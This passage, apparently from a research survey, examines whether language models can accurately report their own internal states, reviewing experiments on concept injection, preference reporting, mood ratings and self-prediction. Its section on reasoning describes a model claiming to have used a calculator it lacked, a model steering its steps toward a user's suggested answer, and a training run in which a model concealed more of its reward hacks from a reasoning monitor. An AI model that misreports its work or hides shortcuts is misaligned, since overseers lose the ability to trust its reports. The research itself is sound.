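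Hahami and colleagues also asked the trained models to say which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, a task they had never practised. Llama 1B improved from 30.2% to 52.2%, and the paper presents this as evidence of a general mechanism, but guessing would score 50%. The untrained model usually chose the weaker injection, so training may mostly have removed this bias. The 52.2% also came from a version trained to name the concept as well as the sentence, while the version that reached 60.6% on the original task scored 47.8% on the new one. Llama 3B and 8B stayed below 50% on average. At its best setting, trained Llama 1B compared strengths perfectly, whereas the untrained model never got above 49.9%. The skill therefore transfers under some conditions, but the averages do not support a general ability to read one's own activations.

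The training modestly lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The version of Llama 1B that was best at locating injections fell from 49.1% to 46.7%, and the corresponding version of Llama 8B fell from 69.6% to 67.7%.

### Reports that bypass the state

Training rewards a correct report however the model arrives at it. This creates a problem that Morris and Plunkett (2025) call causal bypassing. Hahami and colleagues explain the term as an intervention producing an accurate-looking report through a causal path that does not include the internal state the report is supposed to describe.

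Suppose a researcher injects the vector for "volcano" to give a model a thought about volcanoes. If the report is introspective, the injection causes the thought, and the thought causes the model to say "volcano." In a bypass, the injection causes the thought and separately causes the word. The report is still true, and it would change if the researcher injected something else. But if the thought disappeared while the other effects of the injection remained, the model would still say "volcano." Control trials without an injection cannot distinguish a bypass from introspection, because they remove the thought and the injection's other effects together.

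Fonseca Rivera's training could have taught DeepSeek such a route. The vectors were built much like Lindsey's, from requests to talk about each concept, so they already pointed towards words about that concept. The model may have learned to put the nearest word into a fixed sentence, which would explain why 40 examples were enough for it to name new concepts. Fonseca Rivera accepts that the model may be matching patterns in its activations without any awareness of its own states.

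The localisation task has a similar weakness. Rubin and colleagues found that their probes could locate an altered sentence in a network with random weights, even when the prompt contained no question. After a strong injection, a probe was right 31.5% of the time immediately after a list of nine sentences and 21.5% after another 256 tokens, compared with about 11% without an injection. Since even an untrained network carries a trace of the injection forward, Llama 1B probably had something similar before its extra training. Hahami and colleagues may have taught it to convert that trace into a number, which requires much less than monitoring its own thoughts.

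Training on interventions still has an advantage over training on ordinary text. When a model processes ordinary text, many of its internal signals rise and fall together, so it can learn to report one of them by reading another. Rubin and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues showing that accurate reports can depend on such correlated signals, and that training on interventions reduces this dependence. When a researcher adds a vector at random and leaves the text unchanged, the model can't infer the answer from the text. But a single injection has many effects inside the network, and the training does not determine which effects the model learns to use.

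To detect a bypass, a researcher would have to separate those effects. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar by holding the J-space at its undisturbed values, and found that the rest of a planted concept no longer produced reports. With a trained model, a researcher could leave the injection in place, block its effect on the model's reasoning about volcanoes, and check whether the model still claimed to be thinking about them. The researcher could also ask the model about a concept that an ordinary instruction had brought to mind, with no injection. vgel and colleagues reason that a model able to detect planted concepts should also have access to its naturally occurring activations. That inference is uncertain even for untrained reports, because a planted vector is often far larger and more out of place than an ordinary thought. It is more uncertain for a model that has learned to report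 only planted concepts.

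## Explaining a calculation, a choice or a feeling

A model can name a planted concept just by reporting what is in its activations, but users usually want to know what a thought did, such as how it led to an answer or why it favoured one option over another. Nisbett and Wilson found that people often misreport such causes even when they remember the contents of their thoughts well. One of the clearest such failures in a language model involves simple addition.

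### Two ways to add 36 and 59

In 2025, Anthropic researchers investigated whether Claude's step-by-step explanations describe the steps it took or whether Claude is sometimes "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion." They traced how features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, influence each other and the answer.

The model correctly gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. When asked how it got there, it described the method taught in schools:

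6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1

3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 95

Inside the network, the researchers found two paths running in parallel. One deals in rough sizes, and combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other deals only in last digits. The model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, so a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they settle the answer:

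rough size: about 36 + about 60 → near 92

last digit: …6 + …9 → ends in 5

candidates: 85 is 7 away from 92, and 95 is 3 away → 95

The network reaches 95 without measuring these distances. Each path raises the scores of the answers it favours, and both raise the score of 95. The network doesn't need to carry a digit, because the rough path already supplies the tens. The method works as long as the rough estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 89, for example, would have favoured 85 over 95.

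The researchers had good evidence that the last-digit path affects the model's answers. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also becomes active when the model reads academic citations. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995, and the model predicts the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for numbers that end in 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

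The model's explanation is partly right, since it did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the final 5, but nothing in the traced circuit corresponds to carrying the one. The researchers think this mismatch exists because the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do them through whatever changes to the network improve its answers. Nothing makes the explanation match the method, so the explanation is a confabulation, much like the reasons Claude made up for a prefilled word. A single sum doesn't show how often this happens. A teacher who asked "how did you get that?" might accept the school method as a justification, but it is a false account of what the model did.

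A textbook explanation can also be true. The same researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. They asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model answered "visual disturbances" and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, but features for it were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a disease of the bile ducts or gallbladder.

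This explanation named a real cause, but it is weak evidence of introspection. The model could have produced the same sentence from its medical knowledge, without access to how it reached its answer. The explanation may have been right only because the network reasons about preeclampsia roughly as textbooks do. Similarly, the readers in Nisbett and Bellows's study were right about what influenced their judgments of intelligence because their culture's beliefs happened to be true of them.

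### Preferences that nobody could guess

A stricter test requires a cause that no textbook describes. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created such causes by giving arbitrary tastes to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They made up 100 shoppers, each of whom always chose between two items of the same kind. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The items differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. For each attribute, the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100, and the shopper always took the item with the higher score:

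score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here a₁ to a₅ are the item's attributes, rescaled so that they are comparable, and w₁ to w₅ are the shopper's weights.

Suppose, for simplicity, that Macbeth weighs only three attributes: +80 for ceiling height, −40 for floor area and +10 for natural light. A large condo with high ceilings might have values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, for a score of 72 − 32 + 2 = 42. A small, bright condo with values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 scores 40 − 4 + 9 = 45, so Macbeth chooses it. Common sense would not reveal that Macbeth prefers less floor area.

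Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 50 choices for each shopper. The examples contained the options and the choice but never the weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each shopper, and the researchers estimated from these the weights the models were using. The estimates correlated at .84 (GPT-4o) and .87 (GPT-4o-mini) with the weights the researchers had drawn, so the models had learned the shoppers' tastes well, though not perfectly.

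In separate conversations, the researchers told the models to imagine making a choice for a shopper and to report only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They did this ten times for each shopper and averaged the answers. Because the models had no record of their earlier choices in these conversations, they could not work out their preferences by observing their own behaviour, as Bem thought people often do. The correlations between the reported weights and the weights in use were as follows:

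| Reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, never trained on the shoppers | .10 | −.01 |
| After training on the choices | .54 | .50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |
| New shoppers, before training on reports | .46 | .40 |
| New shoppers, after training on reports | .71 | .70 |

The first row is a control for the possibility that the fine-tuned models kept some of their original preferences and could guess them with the help of common sense. If so, the original models' reports should also have matched the fine-tuned models' weights, but they barely did.

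A correlation of .54 means that the reports explain only about 29% of the variation in the weights (.54 squared), and the .74 after further training corresponds to about 55%. But the researchers estimated the actual weights from only 50 choices per shopper, and errors in those estimates would lower the correlations. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation anyone has found between people's reported and actual weights is about .80.

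The researchers trained the models further on the correct weights for half of the shoppers, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves, so the improvement did not come from memorising the answers. The models also improved on 100 new shoppers, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal, for whom they had only their ordinary beliefs about what such a person might like.

This last result is the most useful in practice, because developers want reports about preferences that nobody deliberately trained into a model. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the models' ordinary preferences are not random and a model could guess many of them from what people usually like. Some of the gain may also have come from learning how to use the scale from −100 to +100. The lower figure of .54 is stronger evidence because it concerns random weights that the models had not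 been trained to report.

Even that figure does not show that the models introspected. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test for introspection, and that training on the choices may also have taught the models to describe the weights. GPT-4o might have stored something like "Macbeth likes small condos" as a fact about a character, and used it both to choose for Macbeth and to answer questions about him. It could also have learned the description separately from whatever drives its choices, in which case its reports would not depend on the process they describe. The same may be true of trained reports of planted concepts. To test whether the reports depend on that process, researchers would have to intervene inside the network to change how strongly ceiling height affects the choices, then check whether the reported weight changes too.

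### Predicting the result of an experiment on oneself

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) came closer to this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They ran interpretability experiments on a fixed model, usually Llama 3.1 8B, and used the results as the correct answers when training a copy of the model to predict them in words.

Li and colleagues asked the copy three kinds of question. The first was which inputs activate a given direction in the residual stream. If the direction is active on "Tokyo," "NYC" and "Paris," a good answer is "city names." The second was how the output would change if the researchers copied in activations from a different sentence, such as from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of." The third was how the answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a line that reads "Hint: B," were removed. Debrief answers a question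 like the third by rerunning the pilot's decision with one item missing, whereas Li and colleagues' model has to predict the result without a rerun.

They also trained other models to explain the same target. The table compares how well each model described directions that were not in its training data, using two scores out of 100. The first is another model's rating of how closely the description matched an existing one. The second measures how well a description of a whole activation, not just a single feature, predicts where similar activations occur.

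| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Trained Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Trained post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Trained Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Trained Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Reusing the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B | 40.1 | 43.3 |

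Training clearly helped the model describe features, and the copy did more than repeat the nearest description it had learned. It also did better than a much larger model, especially on whole activations. Li and colleagues found a similar advantage for a model's own copy on the other two kinds of question, which they take as evidence of privileged access.

But close relatives of the target described its features as well as a copy of the target did. Models explained those features better when their internal representations were more similar to the target's. Their success apparently comes from representing things in a similar way, which need not involve self-knowledge. The task also differs from noticing a thought, because the researchers insert the direction into the explainer's input as though it were a word. The explainer translates what it is given, while a model that introspects would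 have to find the relevant state in its own processing.

*Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2024) discusses two further difficulties. Training a model to explain itself may change its behaviour, so that the explanations it learned no longer apply. Many questions about causes also have obvious answers. Anyone can predict that "Paris" matters more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of," so a correct answer does not show that the model can introspect. A good test has to focus on cases where the obvious answer is wrong, as it is for 36 + 59.

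### Why a preference may be easier to report than a carry

Plunkett and colleagues' models reported arbitrary weights moderately well without practice, while Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it did an easy sum. One likely reason is that Macbeth's dislike of space has a name and affects many choices, while the rough path in the sum is a brief step with no everyday name. The preeclampsia step is also brief but has a name, and Gurnee and colleagues found that the part of Claude's activations tied to words contributes to both reasoning and reports.

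The questions also differed. Plunkett and colleagues listed the five attributes and asked for a number for each, whereas Claude had to come up with the steps itself. There was a familiar explanation of how to do the sum, but not of Macbeth's tastes. A model tends to repeat a standard explanation from its training text whether or not its network works that way.

Models therefore seem better at reporting which named factors matter to them than at describing how they combine those factors. This pattern comes from a few studies of different models and could turn out to be wrong. Plunkett and colleagues did not ask their models how they combined the five weights to make a choice. A model that correctly reported a strong preference for high ceilings might still have claimed, falsely, that it had ruled out every condo with low ceilings and then compared the rest.

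### Rating a mood from 0 to 9

A model's reports of its moods are harder to check, because nobody outside the model knows the right answer. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, looked for that answer in the model's activations. They studied four emotive states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They define these states by their place in the network and their effects, without claiming that the model feels anything.

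For each state, they built a probe by having a model answer neutral questions, such as how photosynthesis works, under instructions that induced opposite moods. For wellbeing, they subtracted the average activations for "sad" from those for "happy" to get a direction. The probe score measures how far the model's activations lie along that direction.

Martorell and Bianchi's main model, Llama 3.2 3B, held 40 ten-turn conversations about everyday matters such as meal planning, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. After each turn, they asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, to rate one state from 0 to 9, such as how happy it was "right now." They compared the rating with the probe score for the model's last reply before the question.

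The model's literal answers were nearly useless. It gave much the same number every time, using on average between 1.1 and 3.9 different values depending on the state. Martorell and Bianchi therefore calculated an expected rating from the probabilities that the model assigned to each digit:

expected rating = 0 · P(0) + 1 · P(1) + … + 9 · P(9)

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 10% to a rating of 6, 60% to 7 and 30% to 8. Its expected rating is 0.6 + 4.2 + 2.4 = 7.2. If the probabilities later change to 5%, 50% and 45%, the expected rating rises to 7.4, although the most likely answer is still 7.

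These expected ratings matched the probes much better. The rank correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers agree on order, was .76 for interest, .68 for wellbeing, .51 for impulsivity and .40 for focus. When random directions replaced the probes, the correlations ranged from −.11 to .17. The correlation with the probes was already significant on the first turn for every state except focus, so it was not only a result of ratings and probe scores both drifting during a conversation.

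Martorell and Bianchi then added each probe's direction to the activations, a technique called steering. Steering the model towards "happy" raised its rating of its own happiness, and steering had the expected effect for the other states too. In the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the probe score explained about 93% of the variation in the ratings in the best case. The results replicated only partly in other model families.

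Martorell and Bianchi conclude that numeric self-reports could be a practical way to track a model's internal states, alongside methods that read the activations directly, but there are reasons for caution. A cheerful exchange about a holiday could raise both the probe score and the rating, and an outside reader could also have rated its mood. Steering towards "happy" might have made high numbers more likely without the model reading its mood at all. Over the course of a conversation, the impulsivity ratings fell while the probe score rose slightly, and the wellbeing ratings rose while the probe score stayed flat. They suggest that the ratings might capture something the probe misses, but the ratings may also drift for reasons unrelated to the model's internal states.

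The question may also change the model's state considerably before the model produces a digit. Asking how happy the model is "right now" introduces the idea of happiness and prompts the assistant character's usual way of talking about itself. The probe scores cannot measure this effect because they come from the reply before the question.

If the question shifted the model's state by the same amount every time, the ratings could still show which conversations had put the model in a better mood, just as a thermometer that warmed every sample by three degrees would still rank the samples correctly. But the ratings would not show how happy the model had been before the question, and if the shift varied between conversations, the ranking could be wrong too.

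### Reasoning as a running report

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The steps they describe may differ from the ones the network takes, even though the model writes them while working, not afterwards. Some of the description may be true because the model goes on to follow its own text.

Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's accounts of its calculations were sometimes accurate and sometimes not. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, its features showed that it took the square root of 64, as its reasoning indicated. When it had to work out the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot do directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the traced circuit suggested that it was guessing. In another version of the problem, the user suggested an answer, and the model chose intermediate steps that would lead to it.

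That last case is hard to detect by reading the reasoning, because each step looks like ordinary arithmetic. Researchers therefore often introduce the influence themselves. They give a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a line that recommends option B. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Suppose a model chooses B in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 60 of 100 with it. The hint is then responsible for about 40 of the 60 answers, although nobody can tell which ones. If the model credits the hint in its reasoning in only 10 runs, it has left out the hint's influence in at least 30. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar comparison for their word pairs.

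Plunkett and colleagues cite several studies of this kind, including Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), which found that models' written reasoning sometimes leaves out factors that determine their answers. They point out that such tests measure what a model volunteers, while their own measure what it can report when asked. A model that never mentions a hint might still identify its effect if asked how much each part of the prompt mattered. Leaving something out is also less serious than making something up, as with the calculator, because reasoning meant to solve a problem need not list every influence on the solution.

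Training can make such omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google looked at how often the model mentioned its reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended.

The model left 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned in its reasoning at the start of the run and 36.4% at the end. Words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, so the reasoning would have looked much cleaner, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Of these, the model would have left about 46 unmentioned, up from about 11, and mentioned about 80, down from about 89.

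Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. At the end of the affected run, the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts.

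The model apparently learned from that pressure to mention its shortcuts less often, but not to take fewer of them. Plunkett and colleagues instead rewarded reports that matched the weights they had trained into the model, and its reports became more accurate. They suggest that similar training could make written reasoning more faithful without encouraging deception. They have not tested this, and it would require developers to know what had influenced each answer. Developers can check whether a planted hint influenced an answer by removing it and running the question again, but they have no such check for most of what a model writes in its reasoning.

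## Whether the report uses anything an outside observer lacks

A self-report is most valuable when outsiders have no equally good method. Researchers disagree about whether this advantage belongs in the definition of introspection, so they judge the same experiments differently.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The model need not know anything that an outside observer couldn't find out. Some philosophers similarly think that people understand their own minds by the same methods they use to understand everyone else's.

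Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this is too weak. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, and the person wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly says they have a fever. Their body temperature caused the reading and the reading caused the report, but few people would call this introspection. Song and colleagues therefore require the report to be more reliable than anything an outsider without "special knowledge of the situation" could work out with the same computation or less. It does not have to be perfectly reliable.

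### A model judges its own temperature

The definitions give different verdicts on a model that reports its own sampling temperature. The software divides every logit by this setting, T, before converting the logits into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / Σ e^(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit for token i, and the sum runs over all tokens. With only two candidate tokens, whose logits are 2 and 0, the likelier one has a probability of 98% at a temperature of 0.5 and 73% at a temperature of 2. The software applies the temperature after the network has computed the logits, so applying it cannot affect the activations that produced those logits. The network gets information about the temperature only through the tokens the software picks.

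Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether the model's temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW." At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding for "love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH." Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature shaped the sentence and the sentence led to the answer. They reject a case in which Gemini described how it had written a poem. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini could not have done, and it probably came from how human writers describe their work.

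The temperature report does not meet Lindsey's internality condition, because the causal path runs through words the model has already written. It also does not meet Song and colleagues' definition, because any reader could judge the sentence the same way. Song and colleagues repeated the test with four newer models from OpenAI and Google, at temperatures from 0 to 2, and varied whether the model had to write a factual sentence, a "crazy" one or just a sentence. Every model nearly always called its temperature high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the setting. When the models also judged one another's sentences, none did better on its own temperature than on another's, and accuracy was no better than guessing.

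A model could in principle judge its temperature better than an outside observer could. Its cached activations hold a rough version of its predictions at each token, so a run of tokens it had given low probability would be a sign of high temperature. The four models showed no such advantage. But the instruction to judge "given the sentence you wrote" directs attention to the text, so the test is weak evidence about whether a model could use the cache if prompted differently.

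Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could assess its own uncertainty by privately sampling several answers to a question and measuring how much they agree. Song and colleagues would reply that an outsider could sample the same answers. Which definition is better depends on what the report is for. A user who wants to know how far to trust an answer has no reason to care whether an outsider could have made the same assessment, but a developer who hopes that a model will reveal something its evaluators cannot find needs Song and colleagues' stricter definition.

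### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested for privileged access by having models predict each other's behavior. The researchers also asked a model to predict its own behavior in a hypothetical situation, such as what the second letter of its response would be if it were asked to complete a certain sentence. They then gave it the sentence separately and checked the prediction. The model could not write out any reasoning before predicting.

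Without training, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 32.6% of the time, about as good as always giving the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same examples. On new kinds of task, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. More examples would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off after about 10,000.

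The trained models could also predict how likely their answers were, although the training examples didn't include those probabilities. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it predicts itself well, it should say "a" 70% of the time when asked what the second letter of its answer would be. In one such test, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced the average gap between its predicted and actual frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7 points. After training on another model's behaviour, the gap was 21.3 points.

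Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, with lower layers computing the answer the model would give and higher layers computing the second letter of that answer. This would explain why the models could not predict features of long responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon an answer under pressure from a user, which matters more for safety. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

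Self-simulation gives a model an advantage over a different model, but not over a person who can run the model. That person could give Llama the sentence and read the second letter of its output, with perfect accuracy and about the same amount of computation. The ability therefore does not seem to count as introspection by Song and colleagues' definition, although they cite Binder and colleagues as having found privileged self-access.

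### Grammar and closely related models

Llama may also have predicted its own behavior better than GPT-4o did simply because every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other. A better comparison is with a nearly identical model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) studied 21 open-weight models, some of which differed only in the random seed used for training.

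They used pairs of sentences of which only one was grammatical, and measured each model's preference in two ways:

direct = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

asked = log P("1") − log P("2")

The direct measure compares how likely the model is to produce each sentence. The other measure compares the probabilities of the model's two possible answers when it is asked which sentence is better, or whether a sentence is acceptable. If model A can introspect on its knowledge of grammar, its answers should follow its own direct preferences more closely than they follow those of model B, a very similar model.

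The correlation between the two measures never exceeded .25, even within a single model. Models that were more alike predicted each other better, but once Song and colleagues controlled for this similarity, a model had no further advantage in predicting itself. They found the same when they asked models which of two words better continued a text, including texts made of nonsense or random words, where neither answer was correct.

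This test is limited because a model can answer "Which is the better English sentence?" from what it has read about grammar, without consulting its own tendency to produce either sentence. The largest models' answers were more accurate than their direct preferences, so consulting those preferences might have made the answers worse. The study is good evidence that linguists should not treat a model's grammatical judgments as reports of the knowledge it uses to write, but weaker evidence that a model could not report on itself if asked.

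The demand for a near-twin is still a fair objection to Binder and colleagues' main result, but another of their experiments partly addresses it. They trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further practice at prediction. The earlier version is about as close a relative as a model can have. Where the two versions behaved differently, the retrained model's predictions matched its own behaviour 35.4% of the time and the earlier version's 21.7%.

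### Labels that the input gives away

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts neurofeedback, in which people watch a display of their own brain activity and learn to influence it. A language model read sentences with labels computed from its own activations, then labeled new sentences. Models did this well above chance, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that the models can monitor their activations.

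Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel dispute this in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must use privileged access, so that nobody could produce it from the input alone. It must also use second-order computation, which means it comes from a representation of another of the model's representations. A model uses its activations in every task, including judging whether a film review is positive, which nobody calls introspection. Singh and colleagues compare second-order computation to a "reflective" computer program, which can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on them, while an ordinary program just uses the values.

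Singh and colleagues found that Ji-An and colleagues' labels do not meet the condition of privileged access. Many came from a probe trained to separate ethical from unethical actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. A model that worked out the pattern in the labels could continue it by judging the sentences. Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The new probe still defined a direction in the model's activations, so a model with access to those activations could still have learned the probe's labels. Accuracy fell almost to what the model would have scored by always giving the more common label.

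Other labels came from the direction along which the activations varied most, which had no obvious meaning. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vectors that represent the words before the network processes them. These classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

The same method undermined a newer result. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues gave models prompts that contradicted what they knew, for example by stating that Fiat makes the Infiniti QX, a Nissan car. They measured how strongly the activations favoured each answer and had the models predict this measurement from labelled examples. The models were right between 42% and 54% of the time. Classifiers that saw only two names, such as "Infiniti QX" and "Fiat," were right between 48% and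 57% of the time. The classifiers learned from many more examples than the models did, but they show that predictions this accurate don't require access to the conflict inside the network.

Even if an outsider could have produced a report, the model may have produced it differently. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested this by injecting an activation that encoded the false answer while leaving the text unchanged, and the models' predictions shifted accordingly. Singh and colleagues reply that the models may be computing something from the two names, and that the injection disturbs that computation. Both can be right, because the reports depended on an internal state that a reader of the text could not see, but the experiment does not show that the models represented that state as a conflict between their beliefs.

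Ji-An and colleagues also describe a limited "metacognitive space" in a model's activations, and compare it with a finding from neuroscience that subjects learn more easily from feedback based on patterns their brains already produce. A model might have access to some directions but not to an arbitrary one. This would explain the failure with shuffled labels, but it would not restore the original evidence, because a reader may still be able to guess a direction that the model can report.

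### Altered activations and altered prompts

Concept injection meets the privileged access condition by design, because the researcher changes the model's activations but not the text. Singh and colleagues accept this but question what the model detects, so they added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, such as sushi. When Gemma 3 27B had to choose between answering that a thought had been injected and answering that nothing had happened, it reported an injected thought on 10.9% of injection trials and 48.5% of obsession trials. It never reported one when there was neither an injection nor an obsession prompt.

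The obsession trials are a hard test to interpret with only two answers available. A model that has just read that it cannot stop thinking about sushi has some reason to say that someone put the thought there. The version with a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt, is fairer. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
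|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the obsession prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because, after an injection, Llama attributed the disturbance to the prompt almost as often as it reported an injected thought. However, it reported an injected thought more than twice as often after an injection as after the obsession prompt, so its answers carried some information about the source of the disturbance. That was far too little information to rely on, even though the researchers had chosen the layer and strength at which Llama did best. With the wording they used for their main result, Llama performed near chance.

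Defenders of the injection results can also argue that the test sets the wrong requirement. A model might notice that the concept of sushi is unusually active in its processing and be mistaken about how it got there, much as a person may be unsure whether they remember an event or only heard about it. Singh and colleagues concede that a real monitor could lack information about where its contents come from, and that a model could pass their test without any second-order representation. They conclude that the reports do not track interventions on activations specifically, which is a narrower claim than that the models do not introspect.

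The disagreement with Lindsey is also smaller than it looks. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* claims only a "limited, functional form" of introspective awareness and says that models usually fail to show it. Singh and colleagues say they do not attribute the strong notion to the researchers they criticise, but that a phrase like "introspective awareness" invites readers to assume it. They could not test the Claude models.

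Singh and colleagues describe what would be better evidence. An internal feature that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and other parts of the model should use it, for instance to express doubt. The feature should also be separable from its usual cue, such as an unusually large activation. Gemma's detection circuit partly meets these criteria, since it responds to many unrelated concepts and hardly depends on a vector's length. Nobody has yet shown that models use such a signal for much besides answering questions about injected thoughts.

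### Looking for a cause shared by the choice and the report

Singh and colleagues think that behaviour alone cannot settle the question and that researchers will need evidence from inside the network. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for such evidence in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They studied models trained to choose for fictional characters with random tastes, the design that Plunkett and colleagues had used with GPT-4o. Atkinson and colleagues call a report "introspection" only if it is both accurate and caused by the process it describes.

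They trained open-weight Qwen3 models of several sizes on the characters' choices and never on reports. All sizes learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report the random preferences. By the end of training, the reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models tended to be the opposite of their choices. In a longer run, the largest model learned to report its preferences later than it learned to choose. At step 1,000, its choices correlated with the characters' true preferences at .82, but its reports correlated with its own choices at only .25. By step 3,000, these correlations were .92 and .83.

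Removing the trained changes layer by layer showed that the later model stored the preferences five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that, for the model to report it, a preference has to be available before the layers that put things into words. They tested this on a model with 14 billion parameters, which could not report its preferences when they trained all 40 layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate.

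They then asked whether someone could identify the accurate reporters without reading any reports. For each model, they estimated how much every trained component contributed to the choices (a) and to the reports (b), and compared the two lists:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

If three components contribute (3, 1, 0) to the choice and (2, 1, 0) to the report, the similarity is 0.99, because the first component contributes most to both. If they instead contribute (0, 1, 3) to the report, the similarity is 0.1. Across 32 pairs of models, the average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, the same layer was most important for both tasks. In the inaccurate models, the most important layer for the choice was 11 layers above the one for the report.

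This is the best available evidence that a model's report about its preferences can share a cause with the choices it describes, which Plunkett and colleagues had been unable to show. However, all the accurate models in the 32 pairs started from the step-3,000 model and all the inaccurate ones from the step-1,000 model, so the measure might reflect some other difference between those two starting points. A shared cause also does not establish self-monitoring. As with Plunkett and colleagues' models, the network may store each preference as a fact about a character and use that fact both to choose and to report. This would satisfy Atkinson and colleagues' definition but not Singh and colleagues' condition of second-order computation.

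Whether such reports meet Song and colleagues' definition depends on how much work an outsider would need to do to get the same information. An outsider can recover the preferences by watching the model choose, as the researchers did. But estimating five weights this way takes many choices, and a single report might reveal them with less work.

### When the activations show more than the answer

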